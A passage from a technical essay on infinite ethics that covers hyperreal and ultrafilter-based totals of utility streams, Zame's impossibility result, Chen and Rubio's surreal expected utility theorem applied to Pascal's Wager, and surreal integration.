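He also suggests that a supporter of hyperreals could welcome the indeterminacy, because our intuitions about his example are unsettled too. This is plausible when the candidates are 1, 0 and −1, but harder to accept for S, which is either infinitely good or infinitely bad.

Ord treats a claim as determinate only if it holds under every free ultrafilter. By this standard, it is determinate that S is not finite, that its absolute value is less than ω, and that S − S = 0, but indeterminate whether S is greater than zero.

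Ord also considers averaging over ultrafilters. Intuitively, half of them count the odd places as large and half the even places, so the value of S is the average of ω/2 + ½ and −ω/2, which is ¼. Abel, Euler and Borel summation, three standard methods for assigning finite values to divergent series, also give ¼. Ord only suggests this approach, because he has no satisfactory definition of the average. One obstacle is that the two values belong to different number systems, so adding them requires a way to identify the ω of one with the ω of the other. Averaging would also bring back the value ½ for (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), which the laws of multiplication rule out.

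### Agreement among all ultrafilters

Economists already had a way to compare streams without ultrafilters. Their overtaking criterion ranks stream x above stream y if x's running total is greater than y's from some time onward. Ord notes that this is exactly the ranking on which all free ultrafilters agree.

To prove this, let A be the set of times at which x's running total is greater than y's. If x overtakes y, then A leaves out only finitely many times, so it is large under every free ultrafilter and x has the greater hyperreal total. If x does not overtake y, then the set B of times outside A is infinite. The sets that contain all but finitely many members of B obey every rule for large sets except the rule that either a set or its complement must be large, and the axiom of choice lets us extend them to a free ultrafilter. B is large under that ultrafilter, so A is not, and x does not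 have the greater total.

The same argument works for gambles with finitely many possible streams and real probabilities, if we replace running totals with expected running totals. In Bostrom's gamble between ω and ω + 3, the expected running total after n days is n + 3 − 3p from the second day onward, while the safe option's is n + 2. The gamble overtakes the safe option if and only if p is less than 1/3, the same condition that hyperreals give. So anyone who accepts only what holds under all ultrafilters could do without hyperreals for such choices.

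Ord largely concedes this, but argues that numbers are worth having even when limits could replace them. He compares hyperreals with π. We could always use the areas of polygons that approach a circle instead of the area of the circle itself, but mathematics would be clumsier. The analogy holds for a total such as ω + 2, which is the same under every ultrafilter. It is weaker for S, which depends on the ultrafilter chosen, because a sequence of fractions that converges to π determines its value without any further choice.

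### Harmless swaps

The overtaking criterion needs an order. Pivato gives an equivalent for locations without one. In its simplest form, x is at least as good as y if there is some finite set of locations such that x's total is at least as great over that set and over every larger finite set. This is quite demanding, as another of Bostrom's examples shows:

- x = (3, 2, 3, 2, ...)
- y = (4, 0, 4, 0, ...)

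The running totals are 3, 5, 8, 10, 13, ... and 4, 4, 8, 8, 12, ..., so x overtakes y, staying ahead from the fourth day onward. If we ignore the order of the days, neither wins. On each odd day x is behind by 1, and on each even day it is ahead by 2. Starting from any finite set of days, we can put y ahead by adding enough odd days, or x ahead by adding enough even ones.

Pivato's remedy is to stipulate that certain infinite rearrangements make no difference. Suppose we stipulate this for swapping days 1 and 2, days 3 and 4, and so on. We then compare totals only over finite sets made up of whole pairs, since the swaps leave these sets unchanged. Each pair contributes −1 + 2 = 1 in favour of x, so x is better. In general, Pivato proves that a comparison of this kind holds if and only if it holds under every ultrafilter that respects the chosen swaps.

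This moves the arbitrary choice to the grouping. Instead of pairs, we could group days 1, 3 and 5 with day 2, days 7, 9 and 11 with day 4, and so on. Every day belongs to exactly one group, and each group contributes −3 + 2 = −1, so y is better. Successive pairs are the more natural grouping for days, but if the locations are people with no order, there is no reason to prefer either grouping.

When the days have an order, one can allow every rearrangement that only shuffles days within successive stretches of some fixed length. In Bostrom's comparison with the world of zeros, the two worlds are then equally good, because each stretch of three days adds up to zero. The method also gives a definite ranking of S against zero, but the ranking depends on where the counting starts. S is worse than zero because the pairs 1 − 2, 3 − 4, ... each lose one unit. If the stream starts with a neutral day,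 the pairs become 0 + 1, −2 + 3, −4 + 5, ..., which each gain one unit, so the stream is better than zero.

Admitting as many swaps as possible also brings in free ultrafilters. Lauwers (2009) found in *Ordering infinite utility streams* that the largest groups of permutations made up of finite cycles involve free ultrafilters on the partitions of the whole numbers.

Pivato proposes to treat options as "virtually indifferent" in practice when the ultrafilters that respect the chosen swaps rank them differently. This is risky if it means being willing to exchange one option for the other. If no infinite swaps count as harmless, S′ is virtually indifferent to a world of zeros, and so is S. Someone who exchanges S′ for the zeros and then the zeros for S ends up 7 units worse off.

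### No complete ranking can be written down

In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) shows that no method can rank all streams without such arbitrariness if it respects finite anonymity and the Pareto principle, even in the weak form that applies only when everyone gains. The arbitrariness is therefore a weaker objection to hyperreals than it would be if another method could avoid it.

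In his proof, Zame draws two streams at random, with every entry between 0 and 1, and supposes that the event "the first stream is better" has a well-defined probability. Since finite swaps make no difference to the ranking, a standard theorem implies that this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, "the second stream is better" has the same probability, and both can't be 1, so the two streams tie with probability 1. We can therefore fix a stream that ties with almost every other. Zame then takes a set of streams that tie with it and have a little room for improvement in every entry, choosing the room so that the set has probability greater than ½. He raises every entry slightly, in a way that preserves this probability. By Pareto, all the raised streams are better than the fixed stream. But the streams that don't tie with the fixed stream have probability 0, which is a contradiction.

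So the set of pairs in which one stream is at least as good as the other is non-measurable, meaning it has no well-defined probability. Proving that such sets exist requires more than the axiom of dependent choice, a weaker form of the axiom of choice that suffices for almost all of economics and classical analysis. Zame concludes that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking of this kind, even if one exists.

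Another theorem in Zame's paper, that almost all pairs of streams must tie or be incomparable, is false. Greinecker and Nielsen show this in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, using the axiom of choice to construct a complete ranking in which almost no pairs tie. The results about measurability and explicit description stand, because their proofs use the faulty step only for sets assumed to be measurable, and it is valid for those.

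Lauwers (2010) reached the same conclusion by a different route in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*. Proving that a non-Ramsey set exists also requires the axiom of choice. Dubey and Laguzzi (2019), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, link such rankings to non-Baire sets, a topological counterpart of non-measurable sets.

These results greatly weaken the complaint that hyperreals in particular are arbitrary. Any number system, including the surreals, that ranked all streams and respected both principles would have the same defect. A critic who wants an explicit method has to leave some pairs unranked or give up one of the principles, as discounting gives up finite anonymity. But the results don't justify any particular ultrafilter. If an ultrafilter ranks S above zero, the fact that every alternative is also indescribable is no reason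 to believe that S is good.

The results also concern rankings of all streams. If we consider only streams that eventually repeat a fixed pattern, we can compare two of them by their running totals at the end of each common period. This ranking is complete and explicit and satisfies Strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but it still depends on where we start counting.

The problem remains even in a hyperreal field that can be defined explicitly, such as the one defined by the logicians Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah. To total a stream in that field, one has to stop the sum at some infinite whole number N. The total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... is 0 if N is even and 1 if N is odd, and similar questions arise for every other set of places. An explicit description of N would settle all these questions and so yield an explicit complete ranking, which Zame's result rules out.

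## Chen and Rubio's surreal expected utility

Zame's result concerns rankings of endless streams. A theory of gambles with finitely many outcomes doesn't have to rank such streams, so it can use infinite numbers without an ultrafilter. Chen and Rubio propose such a theory. They take the payoffs as given and allow both payoffs and probabilities to be surreal numbers.

### Six coin flips

Chen and Rubio try out the theory on six coin flips. The first two are the flips without and with a consolation on tails. The extended real line ties the first three and gives the other three no value. Replacing ∞ with the surreal ω gives each flip its own value:

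| Flip | Chance of heads | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .5 | ω | 0 | .5ω |
| 2 | .5 | ω | 10,000 | .5ω + 5,000 |
| 3 | .5 | ω | −10,000 | .5ω − 5,000 |
| 4 | .5 | ω | −ω | 0 |
| 5 | .9 | ω | −ω | .8ω |
| 6 | .1 | ω | −ω | −.8ω |

Flip 2 now beats flip 1, which beats flip 3. This restores dominance reasoning, which favours an option that is never worse than another and has some chance of being better. Flip 5 also beats flip 4, which beats flip 6.

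These rankings would be the same for any other infinite prize. If heads has utility a, tails has utility −b and the chance of heads is p, the expected utility is pa − (1 − p)b, which rises with p for all positive a and b. However, flip 4 is worth 0 only if the misery is exactly as large as the bliss. If tails had utility −2ω, the flip would be worth −ω/2, and it would be better not to play.

### The representation theorem

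The table doesn't show that a rational person has to maximise these numbers. For finite payoffs, the usual argument for maximising expected utility is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Under this theorem, preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms exactly when they rank the lotteries by the expected value of some real-valued utility function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* gives an example of how infinite payoffs violate the continuity axiom. Someone prefers salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between salvation and nothing to be exactly as good as a guaranteed dollar. But if salvation is infinitely good, any positive real probability of it is better than the dollar, and zero probability is worse.

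Surreal probabilities fill this gap, since a 1/ω chance of a prize worth ω is worth exactly 1. Chen and Rubio therefore keep the first two axioms of the classical theorem and adapt the others:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- **Continuity\*:** if y ranks between x and z, there is a surreal probability p such that x with probability p, and otherwise z, is exactly as good as y.
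- **Independence\*:** x is at least as good as y if and only if px + (1 − p)z is at least as good as py + (1 − p)z, for every lottery z and every surreal p above 0 and up to 1.

Preferences meet these four conditions exactly when there is a surreal-valued function U that gives better lotteries higher values and satisfies

U(px + (1 − p)y) = pU(x) + (1 − p)U(y).

The proof constructs U from a best lottery b and a worst lottery w. By Continuity\*, every lottery x is exactly as good as some mixture of b and w. By Independence\*, a mixture with more of b is always better, so this mixture is unique, and U(x) is the probability it gives to b. To find the utility of a mixture that gives x with probability p and y with probability 1 − p, we replace x and y with their equivalent mixtures of b and w, which Independence\* allows. The result gives b a total probability of pU(x) + (1 − p)U(y), so the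 formula holds.

Every utility in this proof lies between 0 and 1, so none is infinite. If salvation is the best outcome and getting nothing is the worst, their utilities are 1 and 0, and a dollar might have utility 1/ω. Multiplying all utilities by ω doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes the dollar worth 1 and salvation worth ω. Saying that salvation is worth ω when a dollar is worth 1 therefore means that a sure dollar is exactly as good as a 1/ω chance of salvation.

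### What the continuity axiom costs

Chen and Rubio describe a woman, Theresa, whom no sum of money can sway unless the credences (degrees of belief) involved differ by a small enough infinitesimal. Suppose that what she cares about is worth ω to her and a dollar is worth 1. If she accepts m dollars for something that lowers her chance of getting what she cares about by δ, she loses δω in expected utility and gains m. She should therefore accept only if δ is less than m/ω, which is smaller than every positive real number but larger than some infinitesimals.

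A more devoted person would refuse even then. Hájek models such a person with two kinds of value, earthly and heavenly. The person compares options by their heavenly expectation first and uses earthly expectation only to break ties, so even an infinitesimal gain in the chance of heaven outweighs any amount of money. These preferences violate Continuity\*, because no chance of heaven is exactly as good as a dollar. If rationality requires the axiom, this person is irrational and Theresa is not, although they differ only over infinitesimal chances.

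The axiom also excludes someone who prefers a dollar to every infinitesimal chance of heaven, but prefers every larger chance of heaven to the dollar. This seems a sensible way to treat infinitesimals, but there is no probability at which this person is indifferent, because no surreal probability lies above all the infinitesimals and below all the other positive numbers.

Chen and Rubio (2015) had stated the theorem in their lecture slides *Great Expectations* with a weaker continuity axiom, which required only that some mixture of x and z be worse than y and some other mixture be better. This axiom is not enough, because the person who ignores infinitesimal chances satisfies it but has no surreal utility function. It would be enough with real numbers, because every gap between the probabilities that make the mixture worse than y and those that make it better contains a real number.

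*Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011) proves a version of the theorem for hyperreals using only the weaker axiom. It derives this version from the classical theorem by the transfer principle. The result therefore covers only "internal" preferences, roughly those the transfer principle applies to, which excludes a preference that singles out the infinitesimals. Herzberg wrote that it was unclear how to prove such a theorem for surreals. Chen and Rubio's stronger axiom lets them prove one directly.

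One can also drop continuity and keep real probabilities. Durham and Pruss, in *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?*, note that with finitely many basic outcomes, the remaining axioms give each lottery a list of real numbers, compared entry by entry as in Hájek's model. These lists can be rewritten as hyperreals. But if probabilities are real and everything else is finite, a prize of ω leads to the same preferences as a prize of ω², because any positive real chance of either is better than any finite sum. The difference matters only to someone with preferences about infinitesimal chances.

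Philosophers dispute whether anyone has credences that fine-grained. Easwaran, in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that hyperreals draw more distinctions than exist among a person's actual credences. Gallow (2024), in *Surreal Probabilities*, thinks some of these distinctions are real. If someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times, heads on every toss seems infinitely less likely than heads on every odd toss, yet standard probability theory gives both events probability zero.

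Gallow also responds to Hájek's complaint that philosophers invoke infinitesimal probabilities without ever specifying one. From a few assumptions about the coin, Gallow calculates that the chance of heads on every odd toss is 2^(−1/4) · 𝔠^(−1/2), where 𝔠 is the surreal number corresponding to the size of the set of real numbers. The result is impressive, but it depends mostly on the symmetry and independence of the coin tosses, and nothing similar is available for the existence of God. Gallow finds Chen and Rubio's use of surreals for Pascal's Wager hard to evaluate while surreal probability is so little developed.

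### Pascal's Wager with surreal numbers

Surreal utilities remove the objection that tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is as good as wagering outright. If the probability of God's existence is 1/10 and salvation is worth ω, wagering outright is worth ω/10 plus something finite, while tossing a coin is worth ω/20 plus something finite. In general, a strategy that leads to wagering with probability p < 1 gets only p times the infinite part, which is smaller because pω < ω. Going out for a beer, which might lead to wagering, still has infinite expected utility, but much less. Hájek had already made this calculation with surreals in 2003.

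In this simple version with one God, anyone whose credence is positive and not infinitesimal should wager. Hájek, following Graham Oppy, shows that an infinitesimal credence may not be enough. If salvation is worth ω, then with credence 1/ω it contributes only 1 unit to the expected utility of wagering, and the pleasures of an unbelieving life may be worth more. With credence 1/√ω it contributes √ω, which is still infinite. So the advice to someone with an infinitesimal credence depends on exactly which infinite number salvation is worth. Hájek thinks Pascal saw this problem, because Pascal restricts the argument to cases without "an infinity of chances of loss".

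Chen and Rubio then turn to the objection that there are many possible gods. They give a table of three gods and atheism, in which the payoffs can be infinite. A person with credences of .5, .3 and .1 in the gods and .1 in atheism does best by worshipping Zeus, for an expected utility of .7ω + 10. With credences of .1, .2, .2 and .5, the best choice is atheism, at .3ω + 50. The comparison starts with the infinite parts, which vary with the credences.

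Chen and Rubio conclude that the Wager is mathematically coherent but doesn't establish what Pascal wanted, which is that people should lead a religious life no matter how confident they are in theism or its rivals. People therefore still have to weigh the evidence.

This conclusion depends on the sizes of the rewards in the table. Suppose one god offers followers ω and a second offers ω². The second is the better choice at any credence in the second god that isn't infinitesimal, even one in a trillion, so the evidence no longer matters. Chen and Rubio's arithmetic is correct for the payoffs they choose, but their theorem doesn't require rival gods to offer rewards of the same order.

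### Is salvation the best thing possible?

Hájek's main objection is that salvation with a surreal value is not the salvation Pascal had in mind. Pascal wrote "If you gain, you gain all", which Hájek takes to mean that nothing could be better. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² is ω times as large as ω. Hájek's dilemma arises from two requirements. Adding to the value of salvation should make no difference, and multiplying it by a probability below 1 should reduce it. The extended real line fails the second requirement and the surreals fail the first.

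Chen and Rubio reply that utilities are only representations, so the existence of the number ω² doesn't imply that any outcome has that value. Their proof supports this, since it gives the best outcome a utility of 1, and nobody would infer from the existence of the number 2 that something twice as good is available.

Hájek had considered a similar reply, that there might be a limit to how much good a human can enjoy. He answered that God could have created us with a higher limit. His answer is a fair point about Pascal's theology, in which salvation is supposed to be unsurpassable, but it doesn't count against the decision theory, which only has to rank the options a person has.

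Herzberg responds by constructing a set of values that meets both requirements. Its greatest element stays the same when any finite number is added but shrinks when multiplied by a probability below 1. No ordered field can contain such an element, because subtracting it from both sides of x + 1 = x would give 1 = 0. Herzberg's set allows weighted averages, which are all that expected utility needs, but not unrestricted subtraction. His representation theorem applies only under restrictive conditions, including that the person is indifferent among all outcomes other than salvation. Herzberg doubts that salvation has to be unsurpassable, since the salvation of loved ones should make a saved person's situation better.

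### Whether ω is the right number

The surreals need no ultrafilter, and Gallow emphasises that they are much more definite than the hyperreals, since anyone can name a particular infinitesimal surreal and tell it apart from another. The number system is canonical in this sense, but it doesn't follow that heaven has a canonical value. Chen and Rubio stipulate that the prize is worth ω, and their theorem would equally allow √ω or ω² for people with different preferences. ω is the earliest infinite number in Conway's construction, but that is no reason to think that heaven is worth ω dollars rather than ω².

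Herzberg regards this freedom as harmless because the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary even in ordinary decision theory. But setting nothing at 0 and a dollar at 1 fixes both, and the value of salvation is still open. Herzberg's reply works if all outcomes except salvation are equally good, but then 0 and 1 would suffice, without any infinite numbers.

Durham and Pruss, who model human lives as having infinite value, face the same question of why a life should be worth α and not α plus an infinitesimal. They answer that choosing an infinite number is not arbitrary, though the choice of a particular one may be. In their example, a lifeguard can try to save ten swimmers with a 99% chance of success or one swimmer with a 1% chance. If each life is worth M, the first attempt is worth 9.9M and the second 0.01M, so the first is better whatever infinite number M is. This defence works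 for comparisons that come out the same for every infinite M, but it doesn't help when a life must be weighed against an infinite good of some other kind.

### From worlds to surreal numbers

The theory has no rule for calculating the value of heaven from its endless days. The obvious rule would take the earliest surreal number greater than every running total. For an immortal who enjoys one unit a day, this gives {1, 2, 3, ... | } = ω. For one who enjoys two units a day, it gives {2, 4, 6, ... | }, which is also ω, because ω is the earliest number above all the even numbers too. The rule therefore brings back absorption. There is also no least number above all the running totals to use instead, since ω − 1, ω/2 and √ω are all smaller than ω but still above every total.

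*Integration on the Surreals* (Costin and Ehrlich, 2022) explains Conway's own definition of an infinite sum. Every surreal number has a normal form, a possibly infinite sum of powers of ω with real coefficients, such as 3ω² − ω + 5. A series converges in Conway's sense if the coefficient of each power eventually stops changing as one adds more terms. So 1 + 1/ω + 1/ω² + ... has a sum, but 1 + 1 + 1 + ... does not, because the coefficient of ω⁰ keeps growing.

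Order matters for surreals as much as it did for hyperreals. Take a world with infinitely many happy people, each worth 1, and infinitely many unhappy people, each worth −1. The running total grows without limit if they are listed in the pattern + + − + + − ... and falls without limit if they are listed as + − − + − − ..., although both lists can contain the same people. If one stipulates that the happy people contribute ω and the unhappy people −ω, the world is worth 0, and making a million unhappy people happy improves it by two million. But one could equally stipulate 2ω and −ω, and the surreals give no reason to prefer either.

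The same difficulty limits the theory of gambles, which covers only finitely many states. In their slides, Chen and Rubio discuss the Pasadena game, devised by Hájek and Harris Nover, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The contributions to the expected value are 1, −½, ⅓, −¼, ..., which add up to about 0.69 in this order. A theorem of Riemann's implies that reordering the terms can produce any total, and the states of a gamble have no privileged order.

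Chen and Rubio sketch one remedy that admits only some orders of the terms. If terms may never grow in absolute size, the Pasadena series has just one admissible order. They also suggest listing terms from greatest to least, but that fails for this game because the greatest negative term would have to follow the positive ones, and −½, −¼, −⅙, ... has no greatest member.

### Integrating over the surreals

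An integral could replace the sum if value varies continuously over time. Conway, Martin Kruskal and Simon Norton began looking for a surreal integral decades ago, and Kruskal found fundamental flaws in Norton's definition. Shnitman (2024), in *Applying numerosity to surreal integration*, blames many of the failures on the requirement that multiplying a function by an infinite number multiplies its integral by the same number, and drops this requirement. Dropping it would be awkward for expected utility, because in Chen and Rubio's theorem utilities multiplied by ω represent the same preferences, so the multiplication must not change how gambles compare.

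Costin and Ehrlich keep the rule and restrict the functions instead. Without using the axiom of choice, they construct integrals for a large class that includes most functions arising in applications. For example, the integral of the constant function 1 from time 1 to time ω is ω − 1, and the integral of 2 is 2ω − 2, so the two immortals get different totals. As in Ord's sums, however, someone has to choose ω as the endpoint.

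Costin and Ehrlich prove that no such construction is possible for much wider classes of functions. They consider functions that are very smooth but otherwise varied, and that shrink at least as fast as 1/x². They require only that the integral respect addition and multiplication by positive real numbers, not be negative when the function eventually stays at or above zero, and give the right answer for 1/x².

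Even such an integral cannot be constructed explicitly. Costin and Ehrlich show that it exists if and only if there is a Banach limit, a rule that extends the ordinary limit to every bounded sequence and ignores where the sequence starts. The axiom of dependent choice is not strong enough to prove that Banach limits exist. Their proof uses the integral to assign each bounded stream of values a single long-run level. They draw a smooth curve that stays close to the stream, divide it by x², integrate from an infinite number ρ to ρ², multiply by ρ and round to the nearest real number. The result holds for every non-Archimedean field that extends the reals and can itself be constructed without the axiom of choice. The surreal numbers can be constructed this way, but a surreal integral for all these functions would require choices that cannot be specified explicitly.
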